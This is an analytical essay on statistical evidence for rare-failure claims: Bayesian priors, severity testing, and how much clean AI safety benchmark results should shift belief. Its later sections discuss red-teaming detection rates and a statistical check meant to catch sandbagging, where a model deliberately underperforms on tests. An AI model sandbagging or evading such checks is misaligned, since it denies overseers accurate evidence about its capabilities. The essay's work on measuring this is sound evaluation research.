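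Supporting a claim b just above ε is possible but takes many tests, because the number required grows as the gap between b and ε shrinks. With θ = 0.9, the conservative method needs more tests than the classical one whenever b exceeds ε by less than a third of ε.

A stricter claim requires a further belief about lower rates, supported by its own evidence. An assessor could set ε to zero, so that θ becomes the probability of perfection. This makes little difference for the bounded claim. A company that is 90% confident that its cars never cause a death needs 68.6 million miles to match human drivers, instead of 69.2 million.

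The absence claim fares much worse. If the assessor states only θ, the worst prior puts the rest of the probability at rates so close to zero that the tests cannot detect them, and the probability of perfection stays at θ. In their 2015 paper, Zhao and colleagues add one more belief, a probability x that the rate is above some value y. After n clean tests, the lowest possible probability of perfection is

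θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)^n].

Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability that the system is perfect and a 5% probability that its failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, the probability of perfection rises to only 51.6% after 1,000 failure-free tests and 52.6% after 100,000, and further tests don't raise it above that. The tests almost rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000, but the remaining 45% of the probability can lie on rates too close to zero for the tests to distinguish from perfection.

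The paper argues that no reasonable assessor would believe in such a prior, and proposes excluding extreme priors before testing starts. As an illustration, it allows only Beta distributions for the positive rates, and only those whose density does not shoot up near zero or one. In the same example, the probability of perfection then reaches 84% after 10,000 tests and 98% after 100,000. Most of that gain comes from excluding densities that shoot up near zero. This restriction also rules out priors that give each tenfold range of rates equal probability, under which a failure-free record favours a rate of zero only weakly.

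### Guaranteed chances of future success

A user may care more about the system getting through its lifetime without a failure than about whether it is perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo work out the worst case for an assessor who states only a probability of perfection. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, low enough that the system has a good chance of passing the tests but high enough that it could well fail later. The table shows the guaranteed minimum chance of a failure-free lifetime after 10,000 tests without a failure.

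| Future uses | Probability of perfection 50% | Probability of perfection 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 93% |
| 100 million | 50.03% | 90.01% |

A failure-free test record is useful when the future use is no longer than the test, but over 100 million uses it adds almost nothing to the starting belief in the worst case. That case puts the 50% of belief not assigned to a fault-free system on a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million. A system with that rate would pass the tests 99.9% of the time and then fail about ten times in use. When that 50% was instead spread evenly over all positive rates, the forecast chance of no failures in 100 million uses was 99.99%.

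The worst prior depends on the claim, and using the wrong one is dangerous. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that the system is fault-free. For the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the other 50% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, a possibility that 10,000 failure-free tests virtually eliminate. Someone who reused that prior to forecast the next 100 million uses would get a 99.995% probability of no failures and might call it conservative, but the guaranteed probability is 50.03%. Zhao and colleagues discuss this misuse in a separate section of their 2020 paper.

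*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) generalises these forecasts. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and gives each a probability. The paper then proves how low the chance can be that the next m uses all succeed, given any number of past successes and failures. The worst prior again puts all of each range's probability at a single point. If no failures have been observed, that point is the upper end of each low range and the lower end of each high range, which places the probability as close as possible to one troublesome rate in between.

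They tested how much this matters on Littlewood and Wright's rule, which requires a 99% chance that the next 46 uses succeed. They kept the probabilities that the rule's uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above) but dropped its assumption that probability is spread evenly within each range.

| Failures so far | Tests needed, uniform prior | Tests needed, worst prior for three ranges |
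|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

When no failures occur, assuming the worst prior requires ten times as many tests. Nine tenths of those tests are therefore needed only because the prior's shape within the three ranges is unknown.

If an assessor states probabilities for only two ranges of failure rate, one failure lowers the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many tests pass. The worst prior puts the lower range's probability at a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the upper range's probability arbitrarily close to a failure rate of one. Salako and Muhammad argue that this isn't too conservative, because the assessor has offered no evidence against such a prior. Assessors can avoid this result by stating beforehand that the system is probably very reliable but not perfect,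 which takes at least three ranges. Even then, if the middle range ends at 1 in 10,000, no record that includes a failure can guarantee more than a 37% chance that the next 10,000 uses all succeed.

Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility realistic. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause. They may then repair it, which creates a new product that needs a new prior, or show that the design was not to blame. In either case they no longer rely on the original argument.

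### Testability

A different way to strengthen an absence claim is to show that any fault would probably reveal itself. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996), a program's testability is the probability that one test rejects it, given that it has a fault. If the testability is h and the prior probability of perfection is P, the probability of perfection after n clean tests is

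P / [P + (1 − P)(1 − h)^n].

This formula looks like the worst-case one, but here h is a property of the program that the assessor has to know. It rules out failure rates just above zero, where the worst priors put their probability. If any faulty program would fail at least 1 test in 1,000, then 10,000 clean tests raise a 50% probability of perfection to 99.995%.

Earlier work by Jeffrey Voas and others used a program's testability, h, to calculate a confidence level, 1 − (1 − h)^n, that the program is fault-free after it passes n tests. Like any confidence level, it is not the probability that the claim is true. In Bertolino and Strigini's example, 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and each faulty one has a 5% chance of passing the tests. Only 29% of the programs that pass are perfect, although the confidence level is 95%.

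Voas and others also advised developers to write programs that fail more readily when they contain faults. This makes faults easier to find but makes any that remain more harmful. The table assumes 10,000 tests with no observed failures, a 50% prior probability that the program is fault-free, and that every failure during testing is detected.

| Failure rate if there is a fault | Probability of perfection after testing | Average failure rate after testing |
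|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 0.5 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 52% | 4.8 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73% | 27 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 in a million |

Raising the rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 makes perfection more likely, but it also makes the average failure rate over 50 times higher. Only a much larger increase gives a net benefit. Bertolino and Strigini recommend making faults easier to detect without making failures more common. For example, testers can monitor a program's internal state and reject the program if a value is wrong, even when the final output is right.

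The main weakness of this approach is that h is hard to measure. Testers can insert artificial faults and count how many the tests catch, but real faults may be subtler, such as a mismatch between two modules that each work correctly alone. Two faults can also hide each other. Debugging first removes the faults that cause frequent failures, so any that remain are likely to be harder to detect than those the testers have already seen. Perfection is most plausible for small, excellent programs, but these have hardly any known faults from which to estimate h.

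Strigini and Povyakalo dropped the assumption of a minimum failure rate in their later work because it is almost as hard to justify as the claim that the program has no faults. Showing that no fault could cause failures more rarely than 1 in 1,000 means ruling out faults that nobody has observed.

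## Severity: what a passed test has ruled out

When tests find no failures, an assessor who cannot defend a prior can ask the simpler question of whether those tests would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this question. As a minimum requirement, *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2019) holds that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it.

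### The definition

*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) sets two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test. The results must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to give results that agreed less well if the claim were false. The probability in the second condition is the claim's severity. It describes the test, the result and the claim together, and is not the probability that the claim is true.

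Suppose a student gets a very high score on an exam, and hardly anyone who had not mastered the material could have scored so well. On the long-run view of testing, we may infer mastery because we will rarely be wrong if we always do so after such scores. Mayo and Spanos think this leaves out the main point, that the score is good evidence about this particular student. They also go further than Karl Popper, who demanded severe tests of scientific theories but denied that surviving them gives us a reason to rely on a theory in future.

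### Severity after no failures, or a few

Take the claim that the failure rate is below p₁. A clean record agrees with it. If the claim is false, the rate is p₁ or higher, and a less favourable result would be one with at least one failure. At a rate of exactly p₁, the probability of at least one failure in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n.

A failure is even more likely at higher rates, so this is the lowest probability of a failure at any rate that would make the claim false, and therefore the severity of the claim.

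After k failures, the severity is the probability of more than k failures at rate p₁. The table gives the results for 10,000 tests.

| Claim about the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 | 0.997 |
| Below 5 in 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.875 |
| Below 3 in 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.801 | 0.577 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
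| Below 1 in 100,000 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Below 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0000002 |
| Exactly zero | 0 | Refuted | Refuted |

A clean record is very strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in a million. A single failure would barely weaken the first claim. It would also support, with severity 0.99, the claim that the rate is above 1 in a million, because a system with a rate of 1 in a million would have passed every test 99% of the time. A clean record does not support any claim that the rate is above some positive number.

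A clean record fits the absence claim perfectly. But the claim has severity zero however many tests the system passes, because a system with a low enough positive failure rate would probably have produced the same record.

The same tests gave a Bayes factor of 10,001 for a zero failure rate over a uniform alternative. That alternative puts nearly all its weight on rates that the tests would have detected, whereas severity depends on the rates they were least able to detect.

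### Claims with a margin

Researchers who want to show that a difference is negligible face the same obstacle, and many of them use equivalence tests. They choose a margin, then check that the difference lies between the margin and its negative. *Confirming the Null* (Dale, 2023) treats this as a formal model of severe testing. In this model, data confirm a hypothesis if the whole confidence interval lies inside the range of values the hypothesis allows, refute it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and otherwise leave the matter open. An ordinary confidence interval has some width, so it cannot fit inside a single point. Data can therefore confirm that a difference is within the margin, but they cannot confirm that it is exactly zero, although they can refute it.

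A failure rate cannot be negative, so only the upper margin matters, which is the limit on the failure rate. The equivalence test therefore becomes the certifier's usual one-sided test. Dale stresses that investigators must justify the margin themselves, since it cannot be derived from the statistics.

Dale illustrates a loophole with seven tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The exact sequence 1011000 has a probability of at most 0.84%, whatever the bias. A statistician could therefore use a slightly stricter interval than necessary, declare any hypothesis confirmed whenever that sequence appears, and still be wrong less than 5% of the time. This trick cannot justify the absence claim, because it works only with a result that is improbable whatever the truth is, and a clean record is highly probable at every very low failure rate.

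### Severity and power

Jerzy Neyman called it "a little rash" to regard a hypothesis as confirmed because a test had failed to reject it. He advised looking at the test's power, the probability that it would reject the hypothesis if the truth differed from it by a given amount. A tester can calculate power before collecting any data, but it is then the same for every passing result, however narrow the pass, whereas severity depends on the result obtained.

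In Mayo and Spanos's main example, a tester averages 100 measurements to see whether a true mean is above 12. The average has a standard error of 0.2, and the tester rejects a mean of 12 if the average exceeds 12.4. If the true mean were 12.2, the test would reject only 17% of the time, so on Neyman's advice a pass is weak evidence that the mean is below 12.2. But if the average is 11.8, the claim that the mean is at most 12.2 has severity 0.977, because a true mean of 12.2 would have produced a higher average 97.7% of the time. With an average of 12.39, just inside the cut-off, the same claim has severity of only 0.171.

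The same thing happens with failure counts. Suppose a certifier plans 10,000 tests and will accept up to one failure. The plan has an 80% chance of rejecting a system whose true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so its power against that rate is 0.80. If one failure occurs, the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 also has severity 0.80. If none occurs, the severity is 0.95. Under a plan that allows no failures, only one result passes, so power and severity are equal.

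Mayo and Spanos use a fictional Ms Rosy to show how people over-read a pass. She observes an average of 12.3, which does not lead the test to reject its null hypothesis, and concludes that the mean is at most 12.1. That claim has severity 0.16, while the claim that the mean is at most 13 has severity 0.9997 on the same data. A developer who concludes from 10,000 passes that the failure rate is below 1 in a million makes a worse version of the same mistake, because that claim has severity 0.01.

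### Spanos's answer to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

In the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, a p-value rejects an exact value that a Bayes factor supports. Aris Spanos argued in 2013 that severity resolves it. *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Spanos, 2019) makes the case with an example from Stone (1997). A theory predicts that exactly one fifth of certain particle collisions will be of type A, and an experiment finds 106,298 out of 527,135, or 20.165%. The p-value is 0.0027, but the Bayes factor favours one fifth over a uniform alternative by about 8 to 1.

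Spanos thinks it is a mistake to treat either number as evidence for a particular hypothesis. A very large test will detect tiny departures, so a small p-value alone doesn't show that the departure is big enough to matter. The Bayes factor doesn't support 20% in particular, because the same calculation favours every value from 19.96% to 20.37% over the uniform alternative. It favours 20.165% by 722 to 1, which is 89 times as strongly as it favours the theory's 20%.

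The remedy is to work out how large a departure from the theory the data support. In this example, the claim that the true share is above 20.09% has a severity of 0.91, but the claim that it is above 20.2% has a severity of only 0.26. The data therefore indicate a departure of about a tenth of a percentage point, and physicists must judge whether that matters.

The certifier saw 120 failures in a million tests, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. The severity of a claim that the failure rate is above some value is the probability of fewer than 120 failures if the rate equals that value. The severity of a claim that the rate is below that value is the probability of more than 120.

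| Failure rate per 10,000 | Severity of "the rate is above this" | Severity of "the rate is below this" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 1.3 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The certifier has good grounds to say that the system misses the limit, because a system that met it would very probably have done better than this. The grounds for saying that it misses by more than 10% are much weaker, but there are good grounds for saying that it misses by less than 40%. The Bayes factor of 5,600 in favour of exactly 1 in 10,000 shows none of this. Any single rate from 0.8 to 1.7 in 10,000 would also have beaten the uniform alternative if the certifier had chosen to test it.

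Severity also depends on the size of the test. With 10,200 failures in 100 million tests, the p-value is about the same as before, and the claim that the rate is above the limit has severity 0.98. But the claim that the rate is more than 10% above the limit now has a severity of practically zero, so the larger test shows a real but small excess.

### Robert and Sprenger's objections

In a reply to Spanos, Robert rejects nearly all of this. He finds it unsurprising that the data fit some values better than the one under test, since the best-fitting value changes with every repetition and almost never equals the true one. He also argues that one fifth was of interest before the experiment because of the theory, whereas nobody had reason to care about 20.165% until the data produced it.

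Robert also objects that someone must choose how high the severity has to be, which is as arbitrary as choosing a significance level, and how large a departure has to be before it matters. The second choice depends on how harmful a mistake would be, so Robert thinks statisticians should state that harm openly in a loss function. He also complains that Spanos begins by asking whether the value differs from one fifth in either direction, then looks at the data and tests only the direction in which they deviate.

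Jan Sprenger's 2013 paper on the paradox also treats testing as a guide to action, but it replaces the Bayes factor with a score that measures how much worse our predictions would be if we used the exact value instead of the values the posterior favours. Nobody has to believe that the exact value is true to use it. Robert points out that this score also needs a threshold, which the theory does not provide.

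Some of these objections matter less in certification. A certifier fixes the limit in advance and cares only about failure rates above it, so the direction of the test does not depend on the data. The limit also reflects a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. But Robert is right that the required severity is still a convention, and a certifier who demands 0.99 instead of 0.95 needs a reason.

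Spanos's answer is less useful for the absence claim. After a clean record, there is no rejection to interpret, and a severity of zero only means, as the confidence bound already implies, that very low positive rates remain possible. A Bayesian with good reasons for a particular prior on those rates will not accept this as a refutation, because the prior contains information that the severity calculation does not use.

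### Is it just the confidence bound again?

In simple problems, severity and confidence bounds agree numerically. Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, show that the severity of a claim is one minus the p-value for the opposite claim. After a test with no failures, a claim that the rate is below p₁ therefore has severity 0.95 exactly when p₁ is the 95% upper confidence bound. *Severity Testing*, a primer on Mayo's method, recommends reading severity off confidence intervals.

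Severity adds a separate grade for each claim. From a 95% bound of 3 in 10,000, a certifier can tell that the data do not establish a rate below 1 in 10,000 or below 1 in a million. The severities, 0.63 for the first claim and 0.01 for the second, show how much weaker the evidence is for the second. Mayo and Spanos recommend this kind of check especially for tests that somebody else planned and ran.

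Severity shares the confidence bound's limitations because the numbers are the same. Glymour, in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, considers a true value exactly on the boundary of a claim. In the measurement problem, the severity is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the sample. A tester who accepts claims with a severity above 0.95 will therefore accept this one 5% of the time. Glymour shows that the tester can remove this risk in the long run by raising the threshold as the sample grows. A certifier may not want to, since they agreed to a 5% risk at the limit, and more testing already makes a system well above the limit less likely to pass.

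Cella and Martin worry instead about claims that a tester makes after failing to reject the original hypothesis. They call severity "greedy" in this case because the tester makes new claims without allowing for the extra chances of error. In one example, 100 readings of water temperature average 151 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is at most 152 has severity 0.84, but only 0.68 on their own measure of support.

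This correction makes little difference when no failures are observed. After 10,000 tests without a failure, their measure gives the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 a support of 0.946, compared with a severity of 0.950. The difference is the 0.4% probability, at a rate of 3 in 10,000, of seeing nine or more failures where three are expected, which would fit that rate at least as badly as seeing none.

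### Prior plausibility

A claim can pass a severe test and still be doubtful. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, calculates that if only one in ten tested hypotheses is true, and tests wrongly support 5% of the false ones, a supported hypothesis has at most a 69% chance of being true. A larger sample cannot raise this maximum while the error rate stays at 5%. For the same reason, 31% of the certificates were wrong when only a tenth of the models were good.

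Mayo answers that a well-tested claim and a probable claim are different things, and that people who argue about statistical reform often want different ones. This is a fair account of what severity measures, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a system may need to know how probable the claim is. The difference shrinks as severity rises. In the running example, the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 has a severity of 0.99995, and Pollanen's ceiling for the same one-in-ten prior is 99.96%.

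Ignoring background knowledge can also make a claim look less well supported than it is. Even if engineers have proved a very short program correct, the claim that it has no faults has severity zero however many tests the program passes, so an assessor who believes the claim has to rely on the proof.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a tester reports one failure in 10,000 tests, on the last test. If the plan was to run 10,000 tests, a less favourable result would have been two or more failures, and the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 has severity 0.80. If the plan was to stop at the first failure, a less favourable result would have been an earlier failure, and the severity is 0.95. The system behaved identically in both cases, and a Bayesian with a given prior would reach the same posterior.

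Many Bayesians think this discredits the method, since a tester's private intentions do not affect how often the system fails. In a book edited by Mayo and Spanos, David Cox and Mayo reply that an inference is always relative to the experiment that produced it, so the same count from two different experiments can be different evidence. *Error and Inference* (Robert, 2011), a review of that book, calls this reply close to circular because it avoids the problem by deciding in advance that the design matters.

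The argument for taking the test design into account is that some designs make good results easy to get. If a developer extends a plan of 2,995 tests to 4,742 after one failure, the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 has severity 0.92 instead of 0.95. If the developer restarts after every failure until 2,995 tests in a row pass, the claim's severity is practically zero. A Bayesian with the complete log would not be misled either, but an assessor who sees only the final run needs to know how the developer obtained it.

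When a fixed number of tests produces no failures, no result could have been better, so the severity calculation uses only the result that occurred. The severity of the claim that the failure rate is below p₁ is one minus the probability of seeing no failures at a rate of p₁. A Bayesian uses the same probability of no failures to update a prior. This case therefore avoids the objection, made by Jeffreys and repeated by Robert, that p-values depend on results that never occurred.

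### Could the test have found this failure?

All these calculations assume that a system with failure rate p₁ would fail each test with probability p₁, and that the testers would notice each failure. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how the testers chose the inputs and judged the outputs, and no formula can establish them. Spanos (2023) insists that researchers check a statistical model's assumptions before drawing any inference from it, but a count of passes contains almost no information for checking them.

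In Haldane's hydrogen example, the severity was close to zero despite the large samples, because the methods of the time could not have detected deuterium. If an automated judge detects only one in ten of a model's harmful answers, the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 has a severity of 0.63 after 10,000 passes, compared with 0.99995 if the judge detects them all. If the judge cannot detect the harm at all, the severity is zero after any number of tests. Testers can measure the judge's detection rate by running the same test on a positive control, a system known to have the failure.

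Broad claims are harder still to assess, because a model could be unsafe in ways that nobody has thought of, and nobody can calculate the chance that the tests would have revealed them. Mayo criticises Bayesians for needing to assign a probability to a "catchall" hypothesis that includes all such possibilities. Robert replies that severity has the same problem, because the probability of a less favourable result "if the claim were false" also depends on what would then be true. This seems right, so severity works best for narrow claims.

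According to Mayo and Cox (2006), passing a test is evidence that a particular flaw is absent if the test would very probably have detected that flaw had it been present. For the Ariane 5 defect, a single test under realistic flight conditions would have been severe, but tests that never reproduced those conditions could not have found the defect, however many were run.

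## How much a clean AI safety benchmark should change belief

A positive control shows whether a test can find a failure at all, but a developer also needs to know how far a clean record from that test should shift the odds that a model is unsafe. Kaur answers this by comparing how likely the results would be under two failure rates, one too high and one acceptable. This method doesn't require a prior over every possible failure rate.

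### The likelihood ratio of a clean record

Let pu be the failure rate of an unsafe model and ps that of an acceptable one, where a failure is a harmful answer. The likelihood ratio of a clean record of n independent tests is its probability for the unsafe model divided by its probability for the acceptable one:

[(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]^n.

This is a Bayes factor between two single rates, so there is no prior to average over.

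Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, with an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000. For a perfect score, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A developer who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the unsafe rate a 44% probability after seeing that score. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%.

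To find how many clean tests bring the ratio down to a target τ, set the formula equal to τ and take logarithms. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the answer is approximately

n ≈ ln(1/τ) / [pu(1 − r)],

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. The table gives exact numbers for r = ½.

| Unsafe rate, compared with half of it | Tests to shift the odds by 2 | By 10 | By 100 |
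|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Each further tenfold increase in the odds takes the same number of additional tests, but that number is ten times larger for a failure rate ten times lower.

Shifting the odds also takes more clean tests than ruling out a rate. A certifier can reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence after 2,995 clean tests. Shifting the odds by a factor of 20 from that rate toward an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000 takes 5,987, because a model with the acceptable rate would often fail at least one test too.

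### Rates that no feasible benchmark can reach

The formula also works in reverse. If a developer can run at most N tests, a clean record can shift the odds by the chosen factor only when the unsafe rate is above

ln(1/τ) / [N(1 − r)].

Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 tests are feasible. A clean record of that size can halve the odds only if the unsafe rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can cut them tenfold only if it is above about 1 in 22,000. If the rate is below the threshold, no choice of prompts helps as long as the tests remain independent draws at that rate. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the threshold, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

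The evidence from clean tests weakens gradually around the boundary. At 1 in 100,000, just below it, 100,000 clean tests still shift the odds by a factor of 1.65. The boundary also depends on how many tests a developer can run, and a million tests would lower it tenfold. But 100,000 is a reasonable order of magnitude for tests in which a model works as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, contains one of the largest recent examples, a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks.

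A developer could also cross the boundary by finding rare failures with far fewer tests than their rate suggests, for example by choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. Kaur considers whether this is possible the most important open question about the result. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove that no such shortcut exists in general. They allow the model to be any logic circuit up to a certain size and ask whether it handles all 2^k possible inputs correctly. If the circuit can be wrong on M of those inputs, a tester who sees only its answers needs on the order of 2^k/M queries to distinguish it from a perfect one. That is one divided by the failure rate, and choosing the queries adaptively does not reduce it. A real language model may have more structure than the worst circuit, so a clever search could do better, but the developer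 would have to demonstrate that.

### One failure against a clean record

The probability of exactly one failure in n tests is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the likelihood ratio after one failure is

(1/r) × [(1 − pu)/(1 − ps)]^(n−1).

The first factor comes from the failure and favours the unsafe rate. The second comes from the n − 1 passes and favours the acceptable rate. The table shows how far each result shifts the odds after 520 tests.

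| Unsafe rate, compared with half of it | Clean record | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.30 times towards acceptable | 1.54 times towards unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.95 times towards unsafe |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 times towards acceptable | 1.99 times towards unsafe |

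The two results carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about

ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

which Kaur calls the crossing rate. For 520 tests it is 1 in 750. Above this rate the clean record is the stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to argue against critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, we would expect about five failures from the unsafe model and between two and three from the acceptable one, so a single failure also favours the acceptable rate. The same is true for any unsafe rate above about 1 in 375. A single failure favours the unsafe rate only when that rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, and even then a clean record is stronger evidence for the acceptable rate.

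### Does it matter that the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one?

Kaur compares each failure rate with half that rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. A certifier's acceptable rate may be much lower, or even zero. The next table keeps the unsafe rate at 1 in 1,000 and varies the acceptable rate.

| Acceptable rate | Shift after 520 clean tests | Shift after one failure in 520 | Clean tests needed to shift the odds by 10 |
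|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.60 | 6.3 | 2,558 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.67 | 60 | 2,325 |
| 0 | 1.68 | Rules out zero | 2,302 |

The choice of comparison makes little difference to how much the clean record should change belief. An unsafe model would pass all 520 tests 59.4% of the time and an acceptable one at most 100% of the time, so the record can raise the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of at most 1.68. Comparing with a failure rate of zero halves the number of tests needed, and for 100,000 tests it moves the boundary only from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 144,000.

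The choice of acceptable rate matters much more when there is a single failure. If the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the unsafe one, the crossing rate rises from 1 in 750 to about 1 in 220. If the acceptable rate is zero, there is no crossing rate, because one genuine failure outweighs any clean record. Kaur's conclusion that small benchmarks are weak evidence about rare harm therefore holds for any acceptable rate, but the claim that a clean record can outweigh a failure requires an acceptable rate above zero.

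Kaur treats whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all as a separate question. If a testing procedure would wrongly report that output 5% of the time for a model incapable of it, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 20. A clean record barely lowers those odds if a capable model would produce the output only rarely.

### Detection rates and positive controls

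A test's results depend on how the testers try to provoke a failure as well as on the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test of hacking ability in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. The instructions given to human or automated attackers also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) finds that the type of risk named in the instructions changes the harm that testers provoke about as much as switching models does.

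Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates with two detection rates. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of the procedure produces a harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. After n independent runs without a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Suppose an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe, so it multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If an unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much.

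If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). Even five failed campaigns in a row, which multiply the odds by 7.6, are weaker evidence than one from the first procedure. A successful attack multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.06, compared with nine under the first procedure. Both procedures have the same 90% success rate against unsafe models, so judging the strength of either result also requires the success rate against acceptable ones.

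To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. A few trials against the control are not enough. If five out of five campaigns succeed, the 95% lower confidence bound on q₁ is only 0.55. With q₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign against the real target might then shift the odds by a factor of as little as two. Testers would need 29 successes in a row to establish a detection rate of at least 90% at the same confidence.

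The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because testers need a model known to be acceptable. If they can only show that q₀ is below some limit, Kaur recommends using the limit, which understates the value of a clean record.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports measured detection rates for a statistical check meant to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. The check wrongly flags 10% of genuine models. It flagged 10 of 11 runs with what the paper calls targeted manipulation, but only 2 of 11 with what it calls uniform manipulation. On those figures, the absence of a flag divides the odds of targeted manipulation by 9.9, but the odds of uniform manipulation by only 1.1. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on eleven runs of each kind. The true detection rate for targeted manipulation could be as low as 64%, which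 would reduce the 9.9 to 2.5.

*CleanScore* (2026) applies the same idea to audits that look for an unfair advantage on the public version of a benchmark. In trials with planted advantages of known size, an audit of 100 items never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less. A clean 100-item audit is therefore no evidence against an advantage that small.

A positive control can also make a test look better at detecting unsafe models than it is. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts that attacker models had written to break earlier GPT models, and notes that the earlier models were therefore expected to score lower. Their high failure rates do not show that the same prompts would expose an equally unsafe new model. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra.

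### How much evidence a release needs

The required shift in the odds depends on the cost of a mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if the posterior odds are at most 1/L. As the posterior odds are O times the likelihood ratio, the ratio must be no higher than

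τ = 1/(L × O).

Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a system is safe and thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. To justify release, the clean results must be at most 0.01 times as likely if the system is unsafe as if it is safe. If the safe failure rate is half the unsafe one, this takes 915 clean tests for an unsafe rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

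For an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the same regulator needs 9,204 tests. A regulator who starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe needs 4,813, and one who starts with odds of 1 to 100 needs none. If a wrong release is a million times as costly as a delay, the number for a regulator who starts at even odds rises only to 27,611. The prior and the cost ratio therefore matter less than the failure rate, unless the regulator is so confident at the start that the rule requires no testing.

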